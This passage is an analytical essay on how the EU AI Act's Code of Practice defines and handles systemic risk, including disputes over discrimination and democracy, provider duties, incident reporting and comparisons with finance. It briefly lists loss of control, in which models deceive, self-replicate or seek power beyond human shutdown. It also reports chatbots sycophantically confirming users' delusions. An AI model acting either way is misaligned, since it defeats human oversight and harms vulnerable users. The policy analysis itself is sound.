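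The drafters removed democracy from the named risks by rewriting the manipulation entry. In the second draft, the entry covered risks to democratic values, such as election interference and distorted public discourse. In the third, it covered targeted distortion of people's behaviour that leads them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made and causes significant harm on a large scale, with large-scale fraud as one example. A campaign that tricks voters into staying at home might still fit. A gradual loss of confidence in all news would fit much less easily, because it need not involve a target or a particular decision.

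### What the third draft changed in practice

In their summary of changes, the drafters gave two reasons for the shorter list. They had focused it on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought some of the removed risks, though serious, were better addressed by the Act's rules for AI systems or by other laws. The other laws they named were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital companies.

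The drafters kept a second list because they were uncertain and did not want to lock in too small a set of risks or assessment methods early on. They therefore wrote the rest of the Code to accommodate risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The third draft still required providers to document how they had selected their risks.

Providers had fewer duties for risks on the second list. The second draft had required a provider to define risk tiers for every systemic risk it identified, including at least one tier it considered unacceptable. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, point out that the third draft made tiers mandatory only for the four compulsory risks. A provider that chose to assess discrimination could therefore do so without defining an unacceptable level of it.

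### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. The other signatories came from political groups ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. Meyer (2025) published the letter in full in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

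The negotiators objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they said they had never intended. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models are in the top tier with the test for which harms their providers must assess. A model enters the tier because of its capabilities or its reach. Once it is there, in the negotiators' view, its provider must assess any systemic risk to the five interests in Article 3(65), whether or not the risk comes from the capabilities that put the model in the tier.

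They drew an analogy with the DSA, under which a platform's size determines whether it has to assess systemic risks. They also cited Court of Justice rulings that legislators must set the essential rules on a subject in the legislation and may not delegate them. On this view, a code of practice cannot remove a category of harm that the legislators put into the Act.

The Act's wording supports part of this. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and society as a whole, and recital 110 mentions both discrimination and harm to democratic processes. But the negotiators quoted the definition's list of interests and left out its requirement that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. That requirement is part of the definition of systemic risk itself, so the drafters had not simply imported it from the classification rules. The negotiators' later account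 of their intent is useful evidence, but a court would probably give more weight to the text they adopted.

The argument about delegation is stronger if limited to what the Code can do. The Code is voluntary and doesn't amend the Act, so the drafters had no power to remove a legal duty. They acknowledged this in the preamble to the third draft, writing that the absence of a specific commitment doesn't absolve a provider from assessing and mitigating systemic risks. "Entirely voluntary" fairly described how the draft presented these risks, but overstated the effect on the law. The practical danger was that providers would do only what the Code required.

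In an information box in the second draft, the AI Office had already noted that all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, need a uniform interpretation of systemic risk, and that the list might ultimately be better placed in the Office's own guidelines.

Benifei told Meyer that he and other negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter, and that he was optimistic about reversing the changes. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, noted the letter's strong wording about the law's scope and its suggestions for improving the Code's language. The Commission withheld its position until the final draft.

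### The objections from civil society

A week before the letter, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, had made a more detailed case in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It objected to requiring both that a model qualify as one with systemic risk and that each harm result from the capabilities that make the model exceptional. CDT argued that this leaves out harms that grow because so many people and firms use the same model.

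CDT also cited parts of the Act outside the definition. Providers must report serious incidents, and the Act counts a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own specifications if technical standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT found it strange that neglecting those rights could disqualify a standard but not a code of practice.

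Both provisions show that the Act's aim of protecting rights extends to general-purpose models, but not that every risk to rights is systemic. Still, the incident rule makes the narrow list look odd, because a provider might have to report serious discrimination after it happens without having had to look for the risk beforehand.

CDT also argued that discrimination can meet the specificity requirement. It cited research which found that larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If a similar finding held for the most advanced models, discrimination would qualify even on the reading that requires those models to make a risk markedly greater. This is probably the most useful reply to the drafters, because it accepts their legal premise. But the research concerns one form of prejudice, and model size is only a rough measure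 of high-impact capabilities.

CDT was wrong to criticize the third draft for omitting environmental risk altogether, because the draft's list of risks to society as a whole begins with risk to the environment.

Organisations and academics including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society sent Virkkunen a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They objected that providers would now select risks rather than investigate them. As a result, independent external assessors would examine only the selected risks, and a provider could refuse to give the firms building on its model information about the rest. The signatories also warned that the Code would be a poor basis for the technical standards due to replace it.

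Their legal argument relied on Article 51 and recitals 110 and 111, which allow a model to be in the tier because its impact is equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and they concluded that a systemic risk need not come from such capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argued similarly that a risk can be systemic simply because so many people have adopted a model. Their example was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was below the computation threshold, judging by the company's statements. The Commission could still designate it, partly because of its number of users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without addressing R1's risks of bias or disinformation.

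The example shows a gap. But Article 3(65), as worded, applies the specificity requirement even to models that the Commission designates because of their reach.

According to Chair AI Regulation's summary, a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow, had already assessed the Code's taxonomy against five factors: impact on the market, impact on society, impact on both, the potential to spread, and dependence on context. He asked whether providers would exploit the vague definition by arguing that a significant harm isn't "systemic" or doesn't fit any listed category. A signatory couldn't easily make either argument about discrimination while it was on the compulsory list, but the third draft took it off that list and so made both arguments possible.

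### The case for a short list

The chairs defended their approach most clearly in a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the "core component" of the definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had therefore assumed throughout that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties.

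The Act's text solidly supports the first claim, because it makes specificity a separate condition. A list that ignored that condition would have been open to legal challenge. But the Act doesn't call any condition the core of the definition, and it names fundamental rights just as explicitly. The specificity condition also doesn't rule out discrimination. If the most advanced models only have to make a risk markedly greater for it to qualify, whether discrimination qualifies depends on evidence about those models. The same is true of manipulation, which the drafters kept on the compulsory list even though older models can also carry it out to some extent.

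The assumption about numbers is relevant to the burden of the rules but not to the meaning of systemic risk, because the definition of a harm doesn't depend on how many companies might cause it. The chairs feared that the computation threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and heavy duties for so many might well be excessive. But in the second draft, the drafters had suggested a different remedy if the number of providers grew, which was to add more detailed tiers of commitments aimed at the models with the largest or most severe risks. A small group of providers might even be a reason for a longer list, since most of them would presumably be large companies with the resources for the extra work.

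Article 56 also required the Code's drafters to take account of international approaches. The drafts mention standards and metrics developed by AI safety institutes, whose work can support a focus on security. The British institute, for example, had dropped bias from its remit less than a month before the third draft. But the second draft's criteria for choosing risks referred to documents with a much broader scope, including the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a G7 code for developers of advanced AI. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, developers following that code should address harmful bias, discrimination and privacy, and the EU's legislators took recital 110 almost entirely from it. One of those colleagues, Caroli, had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

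The joint letter also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which describes biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms. Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, also chaired one of the Code's working groups. A duty to take account of something doesn't require copying it, so the drafters could lawfully choose a narrower list, but the duty gives their choice little support.

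A better practical argument concerned testing. A provider can ask experts to judge whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is much less clear what test before release would show that a model will damage democracy. In the second draft, the drafters asked whether a provider could meaningfully assess a risk and whether someone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. They dropped these considerations from the third draft, on the grounds that such considerations might change or depend on the provider.

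The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a harm that is hard to measure can still be a risk. The third draft allowed qualitative estimates where numbers were inadequate, and its drafters acknowledged that methods for assessing systemic risk in general were underdeveloped. Poor tests are therefore a reason to ask for a less precise assessment rather than none. The argument from poor tests is also weaker for discrimination than for democracy. The signatories of the joint letter pointed out that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had already published a taxonomy of hazards for general-purpose models.

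Companies had also objected to the Code's demands. Meyer reported that the leading American AI companies had stepped up lobbying against parts of the Act, and that Vice President JD Vance had warned European countries against tightening rules for US technology firms. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that, at a civil society workshop the day before the negotiators' letter, an unnamed participant described a need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations.

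The chairs also wrote, in an explainer quoted in the joint letter, that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by using a type of safety framework that many companies already had. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited there seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If the Code followed existing practice too closely, companies would mostly have to assess the risks they had already chosen to assess.

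The Act gives some weight to industry's concerns. Article 1 includes support for innovation among the Act's aims, and Article 56 requires the Code's measures to be proportionate to the risks. Proportionality can justify a shorter report or a simpler test for a minor risk, but not leaving out a serious risk because other risks are easier for companies to manage.

Finally, the drafters argued that other laws already covered discrimination and similar harms. This sounds sensible, because a second set of duties would be wasteful if the first set worked. CDT examined the laws they had named and found several gaps:

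- The Act's rules for AI systems apply fully only to high-risk uses. Even then, a firm that builds on a model must address only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design or development of its own system, or by providing technical information.
- The GDPR protects personal data, but whether it applies to a particular model may depend on a case-by-case assessment of whether the model is anonymous.
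- The DSA's risk assessments apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, so a model's provider may not be covered.
- The DMA applies only to designated companies and doesn't require an assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

Suppose a software firm uses a language model to sort job applications, and the model marks down applicants who write in a certain dialect. The firm has duties under the Act because recruitment is a high-risk use. It can test for the bias, filter the results or choose another model, so CDT probably goes too far in suggesting that the Act doesn't cover bias that comes from the model. But the firm can't retrain the model, and every other firm that uses it has to discover the problem separately. If a general chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in the same dialect, the high-risk rules probably don't apply.

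The drafters' argument has also weakened since the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the part of the Act that was supposed to deal with discrimination in recruitment software doesn't apply.

Article 3(65) doesn't exclude harms that other laws also address. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are already illegal, and both stayed on the compulsory list. Recital 118 deals with overlap between the AI Act and the DSA, but according to CDT it leaves room for systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. It was reasonable to consider other laws when setting priorities, but they were a weak basis for deciding which risks are systemic.

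### What the final version restored

The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final text was published on 10 July. Its compulsory list still had four entries, now called "specified systemic risks". Discrimination, which the critics had wanted restored to the list, was not among them.

They did get a change to the rest of the process. Under the final Safety and Security Chapter, a signatory "will" use the types of risk in an appendix to list risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, and then determine which of them are. The types follow the five interests in the Act's definition, so they include risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A provider can no longer treat the second list as suggestions.

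The final text also partly reversed the change to risk tiers. A signatory must now define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four named ones, the signatory must define other criteria for deciding whether that risk is acceptable. This is a sensible answer to the problem of immature tests, because a provider that can't measure damage to democracy on a scale still has to explain how much risk it would accept.

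The negotiators and civil society therefore won a procedural commitment that signatories must consider harms to rights and society before leaving them out. The chairs and the companies kept the short compulsory list and the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators had wanted providers to assess and mitigate risks to rights and democracy in every case. Under the final Code, a provider can consider large-scale discrimination, conclude that its new model does not make it worse, and take no further action on it.

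In their statement of 10 July, the chairs asked the Commission to make that limit more explicit by issuing enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Signatories would then still have to work through the broader types of risk, but could rule most of them out much more easily.

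## What must a provider do about the four named risks, and about all the others?

A provider that signs the Safety and Security Chapter commits to a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to reduce them and repeat the process. The provider must assess the four specified systemic risks this way for every model, but it has to assess any other harm only if it first decides that the harm is a systemic risk.

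ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a summary from a Dutch organisation, says that providers take these steps before each major decision, such as a large training run. The European Commission's published text is less demanding. It requires the full process before release, again whenever something materially undermines the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and normally every six months for the provider's most capable models. In between, the provider can run lighter tests, for instance each time training has used a certain amount of computation.

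### The four risks on every list

Measure 2.1 of the Chapter governs identification, and part of it simply adds the four specified systemic risks to every signatory's list. Appendix 1.4 defines them, in paraphrase, as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks come from enabling attacks or accidents. A model might make it significantly easier for a malicious actor to develop, acquire or use such a weapon, or might significantly increase the weapon's impact.
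- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's autonomous work on improving AI.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes easier or more damaging, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

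A signatory can't drop any of the four named risks by arguing that its model is too weak to cause it. It has to analyze each one first, and may well then conclude that the risk is tiny.

CBRN risks and cyber offence mainly involve attackers, and loss of control is a safety problem. Harmful manipulation comes closest to a harm to society, since manipulative capabilities could, according to the appendix, undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. But the words "strategic" and "targeting" in its definition suggest that somebody, or possibly the model itself, is pursuing an aim, so the definition fits a gradual loss of public trust as poorly as the third draft's wording did.

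### How any other harm gets onto the list

Under the rest of Measure 2.1, the signatory looks for other systemic risks by listing candidates, analysing their characteristics and deciding which are systemic.

For the initial list, the signatory works from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five interests in the Act's definition. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon":

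- major accidents;
- risks to critical sectors or infrastructure, public mental health, economic security, the environment and non-human welfare;
- risks to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy, the protection of personal data and democratic processes;
- concentration of power;
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

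Concentration of power is a clear case of structural harm, since a few firms or officials could use AI that works as they intended to gain control over others. The Code therefore names harms that are neither accidents nor attacks, and signatories must consider them. Signatories must also consider what they know about their own and similar models, including from monitoring after release, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its panel of scientific experts.

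Appendix 1.2 then separates essential characteristics of a systemic risk from contributing ones. The essential characteristics repeat the three conditions of Article 3(65). The contributing characteristics are that a risk:

- grows with a model's capabilities or emerges at their frontier;
- grows with a model's reach;
- can materialise quickly;
- can set off other risks;
- is hard to reverse;
- lets a few actors or events do disproportionate damage.

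The Chapter doesn't state how many of these a risk needs, so they are presumably factors to weigh.

This list bears on the dispute over the word "specific". On the level-of-risk reading, a risk is specific only if the most advanced models make it markedly greater, so the risk's growth with capability is already part of an essential condition. But Appendix 1.2 lists that growth only as a contributing factor. This gives only slight support to the broader shared-capability reading, because the Code can't override the Act and the chairs read the condition strictly.

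Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, and many of them have little to do with advanced capabilities. They include discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation, the number of end-users and the vulnerability of the social environment that a model affects. So a harm that results from mass use can have a recognised source and still not meet the essential condition about capabilities.

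The signatory makes the final decision. It must describe its search in the Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time of release. The Chapter doesn't explicitly require the signatory to explain why it rejected each candidate. However, signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and give the Office evidence of them on request. Rejecting a serious candidate is presumably a key decision. Outsiders may learn much less, because a signatory has to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

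Two of the Chapter's recitals make a casual rejection harder to defend. Signatories accept that they should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith when in doubt about it. They also recognise that the precautionary principle is particularly important where data are too poor for a complete assessment, and that risk identification should consider where current adoption rates are heading. So a provider can't reject a risk just because few people use its model today if use is growing fast.

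### From an identified risk to a decision

Once a signatory has identified a risk as systemic, most of the work is the same whether the risk is a biological weapon or discrimination. It writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. It gathers information that isn't specific to its own model, using methods such as literature reviews, forecasts, or surveys of people affected by AI. It tests the model, maps the paths from model to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It monitors the model after release.

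The tests must be at least state of the art and reproducible, and independent external evaluators must normally carry out some of them. The Chapter suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days for most risks. These requirements suit some harms much better than others. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, describes safety benchmarks as still in development, with initiatives emerging for categories such as those the Code names. A state-of-the-art test for concentration of power would be hard to find, and questioning a model in a laboratory would not measure it. The Chapter allows evaluations of a model's effects as well as its capabilities, but a provider can study many of those effects only after people have started using the model.

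Formal differences in treatment appear mainly at the stage where the signatory decides what is acceptable:

| | The four specified risks | Other systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | Only if the signatory decides that the risk is systemic |
| Scenarios, testing and estimates | Required | Required once the signatory has identified the risk |
| Standard for acceptance | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
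| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required only if the signatory uses tiers |
| Description of the mitigations needed at each tier | Required | Required only if the signatory uses tiers |

A tier for cyber offence might be that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It sets no comparable requirements for other criteria, which need not be measurable or refer to capabilities. The signatory must still describe them and justify how they ensure that the risk is acceptable.

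The drawback of this flexibility is that a signatory that uses other criteria doesn't have to forecast when the risk will become more serious, or set out in advance what it would do then. Forecasts would be especially useful for slow harms, because these may be well established before anyone can measure them.

The signatory must apply a safety margin to every identified risk and also judge the overall systemic risk. Several risks that are acceptable separately could therefore be unacceptable together. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add mitigations, and reassess the risks.

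### What mitigations can do about an effect on society

The Chapter's glossary divides mitigations into safety, security and governance mitigations. It has no separate class for effects on society, so a provider has to look for useful mitigations in these three classes. This would apply, for example, to a provider that has identified concentration of power as a systemic risk because governments and firms increasingly depend on its model.

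Safety mitigations mostly change the model or people's access to it. The provider can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, block some outputs or release the model gradually. These methods work best when the outputs are recognisably harmful, such as hate speech or discriminatory advice. They do little about dependence, because each request is harmless on its own. The Chapter also mentions offering tools that help others to reduce risks, which seems more promising. For example, a provider could make it easier for customers to switch to another model, although it would have little commercial reason to do so.

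Security mitigations protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They do almost nothing about harms from authorised, everyday use. Better security might even help keep control of a powerful model in a few hands, though that is a poor reason to leave it unprotected.

Governance mitigations include the provider's risk framework, its reports to the AI Office, the allocation of responsibility within the company and the reporting of serious incidents. They don't change the model, but managers and regulators can learn from them about a harm that either might act on. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective across various areas of risk, with 70–91% agreement. They also ranked third-party audits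 before deployment highly, at 62–87%. The survey collected opinions about what would work and didn't measure reductions in harm.

The provider could also withdraw the model. But if its customers moved to a similar model from a competitor, dependence on a few firms would be about as great as before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this difficulty, in which one company's good behaviour may hardly change a structural risk.

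### An example: chatbots and public mental health

Harm to public mental health from heavy chatbot use shows how the process works in practice. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of a crisis. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these approximate numbers:

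| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added together. The numbers are also worldwide. At the same rates, every 10 million weekly users in the EU would include about 7,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 15,000 in each of the other groups.

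None of this shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any large population includes people in distress, and OpenAI warns that its detection methods produce false positives and that small changes in measurement can greatly affect such low percentages. The figure for attachment is perhaps the most relevant, because becoming attached to a chatbot requires using one.

Suppose a provider with similar figures is assessing its next model under the Code. The harm probably doesn't count as harmful manipulation. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a deluded user may well distort that person's beliefs, but it is doubtful whether the distortion is strategic or targets a large population. Evidence that the provider had designed the model to exploit lonely people would change this assessment.

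The harm can therefore be identified only through the search for other risks. The provider can't plausibly leave it off the initial list, because Appendix 1.1 names public mental health and the provider must take its own monitoring data into account.

**It can drop the risk at the next stage**, when it decides whether the harm has the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. With so many users, it would struggle to deny a significant impact on the market. Its best argument would be that the harm isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because there is some evidence that a less capable model was more harmful than a newer one. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that links several cases of serious harm to GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI has since retired. The Journal counted at least seven suicides,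 a murder-suicide and a mass shooting in 2025 that followed long ChatGPT conversations, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot caused them. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that the newer GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o.

This argument is weaker than it looks. When OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated version met the company's standards in 92% of cases and the previous one in 27%. A gain that large within one generation of models probably comes from how OpenAI trained the model to respond, and the Code lists this kind of training as a safety mitigation. The gain shows that a provider can reduce the risk, but it doesn't show that the underlying risk is absent. In the Model Report, signatories have to compare each systemic risk with and without mitigations,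 so a provider should logically consider both levels of risk when it decides whether a risk is systemic.

Still, the provider could reply that if training makes so much difference, capabilities matter rather little. Under the level-of-risk reading, that argument would probably succeed unless somebody showed that, without such training, more capable models cause stronger attachment or more convincing delusions. OpenAI's October figures don't settle this, because they don't isolate the effect of capability. Under the shared-capability reading, the provider would have to keep the risk, since the most advanced models can hold long, sympathetic conversations.

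If the provider identifies the risk as systemic, it has to complete the rest of the process. One scenario might involve a user in a manic phase whose beliefs the model confirms night after night, and another a lonely user who gradually stops seeing friends. For the tests, the provider could follow OpenAI, which had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses. The experts agreed only 71–77% of the time, so even the quality of a single reply is partly a matter of opinion. Good replies also don't guarantee that a user stays healthy, since a person could receive an excellent answer every time and still spend six hours a day talking to a machine. The provider would need to study the same users over months or years to find out whether heavy use harms them.

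Tiers based on capabilities would probably be unsuitable here. The provider might instead set a maximum for the share of weekly users who show signs of exclusive attachment. It would choose this figure itself, and could set it high enough that its model already meets it, then do nothing more. But it would have to justify the figure to the AI Office.

If the risk turned out to be unacceptable, the provider could choose from several safety mitigations. OpenAI had already retrained its model, routed sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It had also decided to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Such measures suit public mental health unusually well because much of the harm occurs through conversations that the provider can monitor and change. A provider has far less influence over the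 combined effect of all chatbots on employment.

Supervision may also be easier when a provider builds a chatbot on its own model. Since July 2026, the AI Office has had sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems built this way, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It can therefore examine both the model's risk assessment and the chatbot.

### Reporting harm after it has happened

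A provider that dropped public mental health from its list might still have to report a suicide, because the duty to report serious incidents doesn't depend on which risks it identified. Article 3(49), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

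- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for model providers to report serious incidents. It specifies that harm to health can be mental as well as physical, and it adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents covered. After learning of its model's involvement, a signatory normally has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other categories. It must report even if the causal link is only reasonably likely. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

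GPT-4o, which has been linked to deaths, was on the market before the duties began in August 2025, so the Act gave OpenAI until August 2027 to comply with them for that model. GPT-5 came out just after the duties began and had no such grace period.

Infringements of fundamental rights may be harder for a provider to notice than deaths. If recruitment software built on a general-purpose model rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, in breach of EU equality law, the model's provider would have 15 days after learning of its model's involvement to report it. But the provider might never find out, because it may see only a stream of requests, not the rejected applicants that the recruitment firm sees. The Code therefore requires signatories to review sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell other firms and users how to report incidents.

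Diffuse harms fit this procedure badly, because an incident report describes an event. It must give at least approximate start and end dates, the victim or affected group, the chain of events and the model outputs that led to the harm. A provider could do this for a suicide after months of conversation with a model, but hardly for a slow rise in loneliness among millions of people. Reports of individual cases can still matter for such a harm, since signatories must consider incidents and near misses when they next look for systemic risks. A series of similar cases could make it much harder for them to exclude the risk again.

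### What signing the Code does in law

Under Article 55(2), as copied on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The article provides a presumption of conformity only through European harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and only for the duties that a standard covers. This presumption means that the law treats a provider as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Descriptions of the Code sometimes claim that signing it gives a provider the same presumption, but Article 55(2) doesn't support this.

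Article 56, as adopted in 2024, also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. Approval would strengthen a code's status, but Article 56 didn't attach a presumption of conformity to an approved code either.

The Code is still valuable to a signatory. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers can rely on the Safety and Security Chapter to comply with their duties. It would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company that had followed the Chapter carefully and in good faith. But a court would have to judge the company's conduct against the Act.

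This matters most for the risks that a signatory drops. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The word "possible" makes it hard to limit the duty to risks that a provider has already judged systemic. A provider that went through every step of Measure 2.1 but dropped the risk to public mental health after a hasty analysis could still be in breach of the Act if a court later found that the risk was systemic.

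A provider that hasn't signed the Code isn't bound by its list of examples, but may find the list hard to ignore. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, describes the Chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape what the world expects of frontier developers. A provider that hadn't considered mental health or concentration of power before release would need a good explanation if most of its competitors had.

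## How does systemic risk in the AI Act differ from systemic risk in finance and platform law?

Financial regulation used the term "systemic risk" long before technology law did. The DSA applied it to online platforms in 2022, and the AI Act then applied it to general-purpose models. The term means rather different things in the three fields, and the differences affect which harms to society a company has to look for.

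### Failures that spread between banks

Suppose Bank A has lent €8 billion to Bank B and has €5 billion of capital, which absorbs its losses. Bank B fails because of bad property loans, and Bank A gets back only €2 billion. Its loss of €6 billion exceeds its capital, so Bank A fails too, and banks that lent to it may also fail. Bank A's loans to households were all sound, so an inspector who checked only those would have missed the danger from its loan to Bank B.

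Hacker and colleagues recount that the term became central to EU financial law after the 2008 crisis. The European Systemic Risk Board Regulation of 2010 defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott define it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts. Steven Schwarcz describes how an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. A single bank's failure would not be systemic by itself, but it would become systemic if the losses kept spreading.

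The AI Act bases its definition of systemic risk on the capabilities of a single model. The risk must also be able to spread along the value chain, but this means spreading from one model to the products built on it. Hacker and colleagues argue that a definition based on one model's capabilities contradicts decades of research on systemic risk, which studied how components interact.

Their objection matters when several models fail in the same way. For example, two providers might train their models on similar data, and both models might mark down job applicants from the same region. Each provider might find a modest bias when testing its own model, but may not notice that the two models together shut those applicants out of most jobs in their field. Something similar can happen in financial markets if many firms rely on similar models and all sell at once.

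In finance, a public body, the European Systemic Risk Board, monitors the whole system and can issue warnings and recommendations. Under the AI Act, each provider makes the first assessment of its own model. Signatories to the Code of Practice are asked to consider similar models and whether one risk could set off others, but a provider usually knows little about its competitors' customers. Only the AI Office can compare the providers' reports.

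A definition of systemic risk copied from finance would cover harms from dependence on a few similar models better than the Act's definition does, but it might cover other harms less well. A model that helps somebody build a biological weapon is dangerous even if no chain of institutions fails. A slow rise in loneliness doesn't fit the finance concept well either, because it can happen without anything collapsing.

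Systemic risk to society is also harder to measure than systemic risk in finance. A supervisor can add up what banks owe each other, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much false information public debate can absorb. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, notes that researchers have no unified theory of systemic risk for society as an interconnected system.

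Palumbo, a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, distinguishes two possible meanings of "systemic" in the DSA and the AI Act. It could refer to risks *from* a system, such as a large platform, or to risks *to* a system that society depends on, such as the flow of information before an election. Palumbo thinks the laws cover both but accepts that other interpretations are plausible. The second meaning is closer to the finance concept and more useful for diffuse harms, since damage to a shared system can be serious even if no individual case looks serious.

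### Four groups of risk on large platforms

The DSA has no definition of systemic risk. Instead, Article 34 lists four groups of risk that very large online platforms and search engines must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

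The list isn't exhaustive. Under Article 33, the duty applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Their providers must assess the risks at least once a year, take measures to reduce them and submit to an external audit. They must also consider how the design of their services contributes to the risks, especially the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

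Article 34 doesn't require a risk to be specific to the most advanced services or to have a significant impact on the Union market. If a political group floods a social network with false local news stories before an election, the network has to assess the risk to the election, whether the stories were written by the newest model, an older one or a person.

| | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
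|---|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | The financial system and, through it, the internal market and the real economy | The interests in the four groups above, and possibly others | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with a significant impact on the Union market |
| Where the risk comes from | Links between institutions and markets, after a shock from inside or outside | The design, functioning and use of a very large service | The high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models |
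| Who must act | The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the whole system; supervisors and banks act on its parts | The platform or search engine, under the Commission's supervision | The model's provider, under the AI Office's supervision |
| What triggers the duty | No single threshold; the Board's monitoring is continuous | 45 million monthly users in the EU and designation by the Commission | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission |

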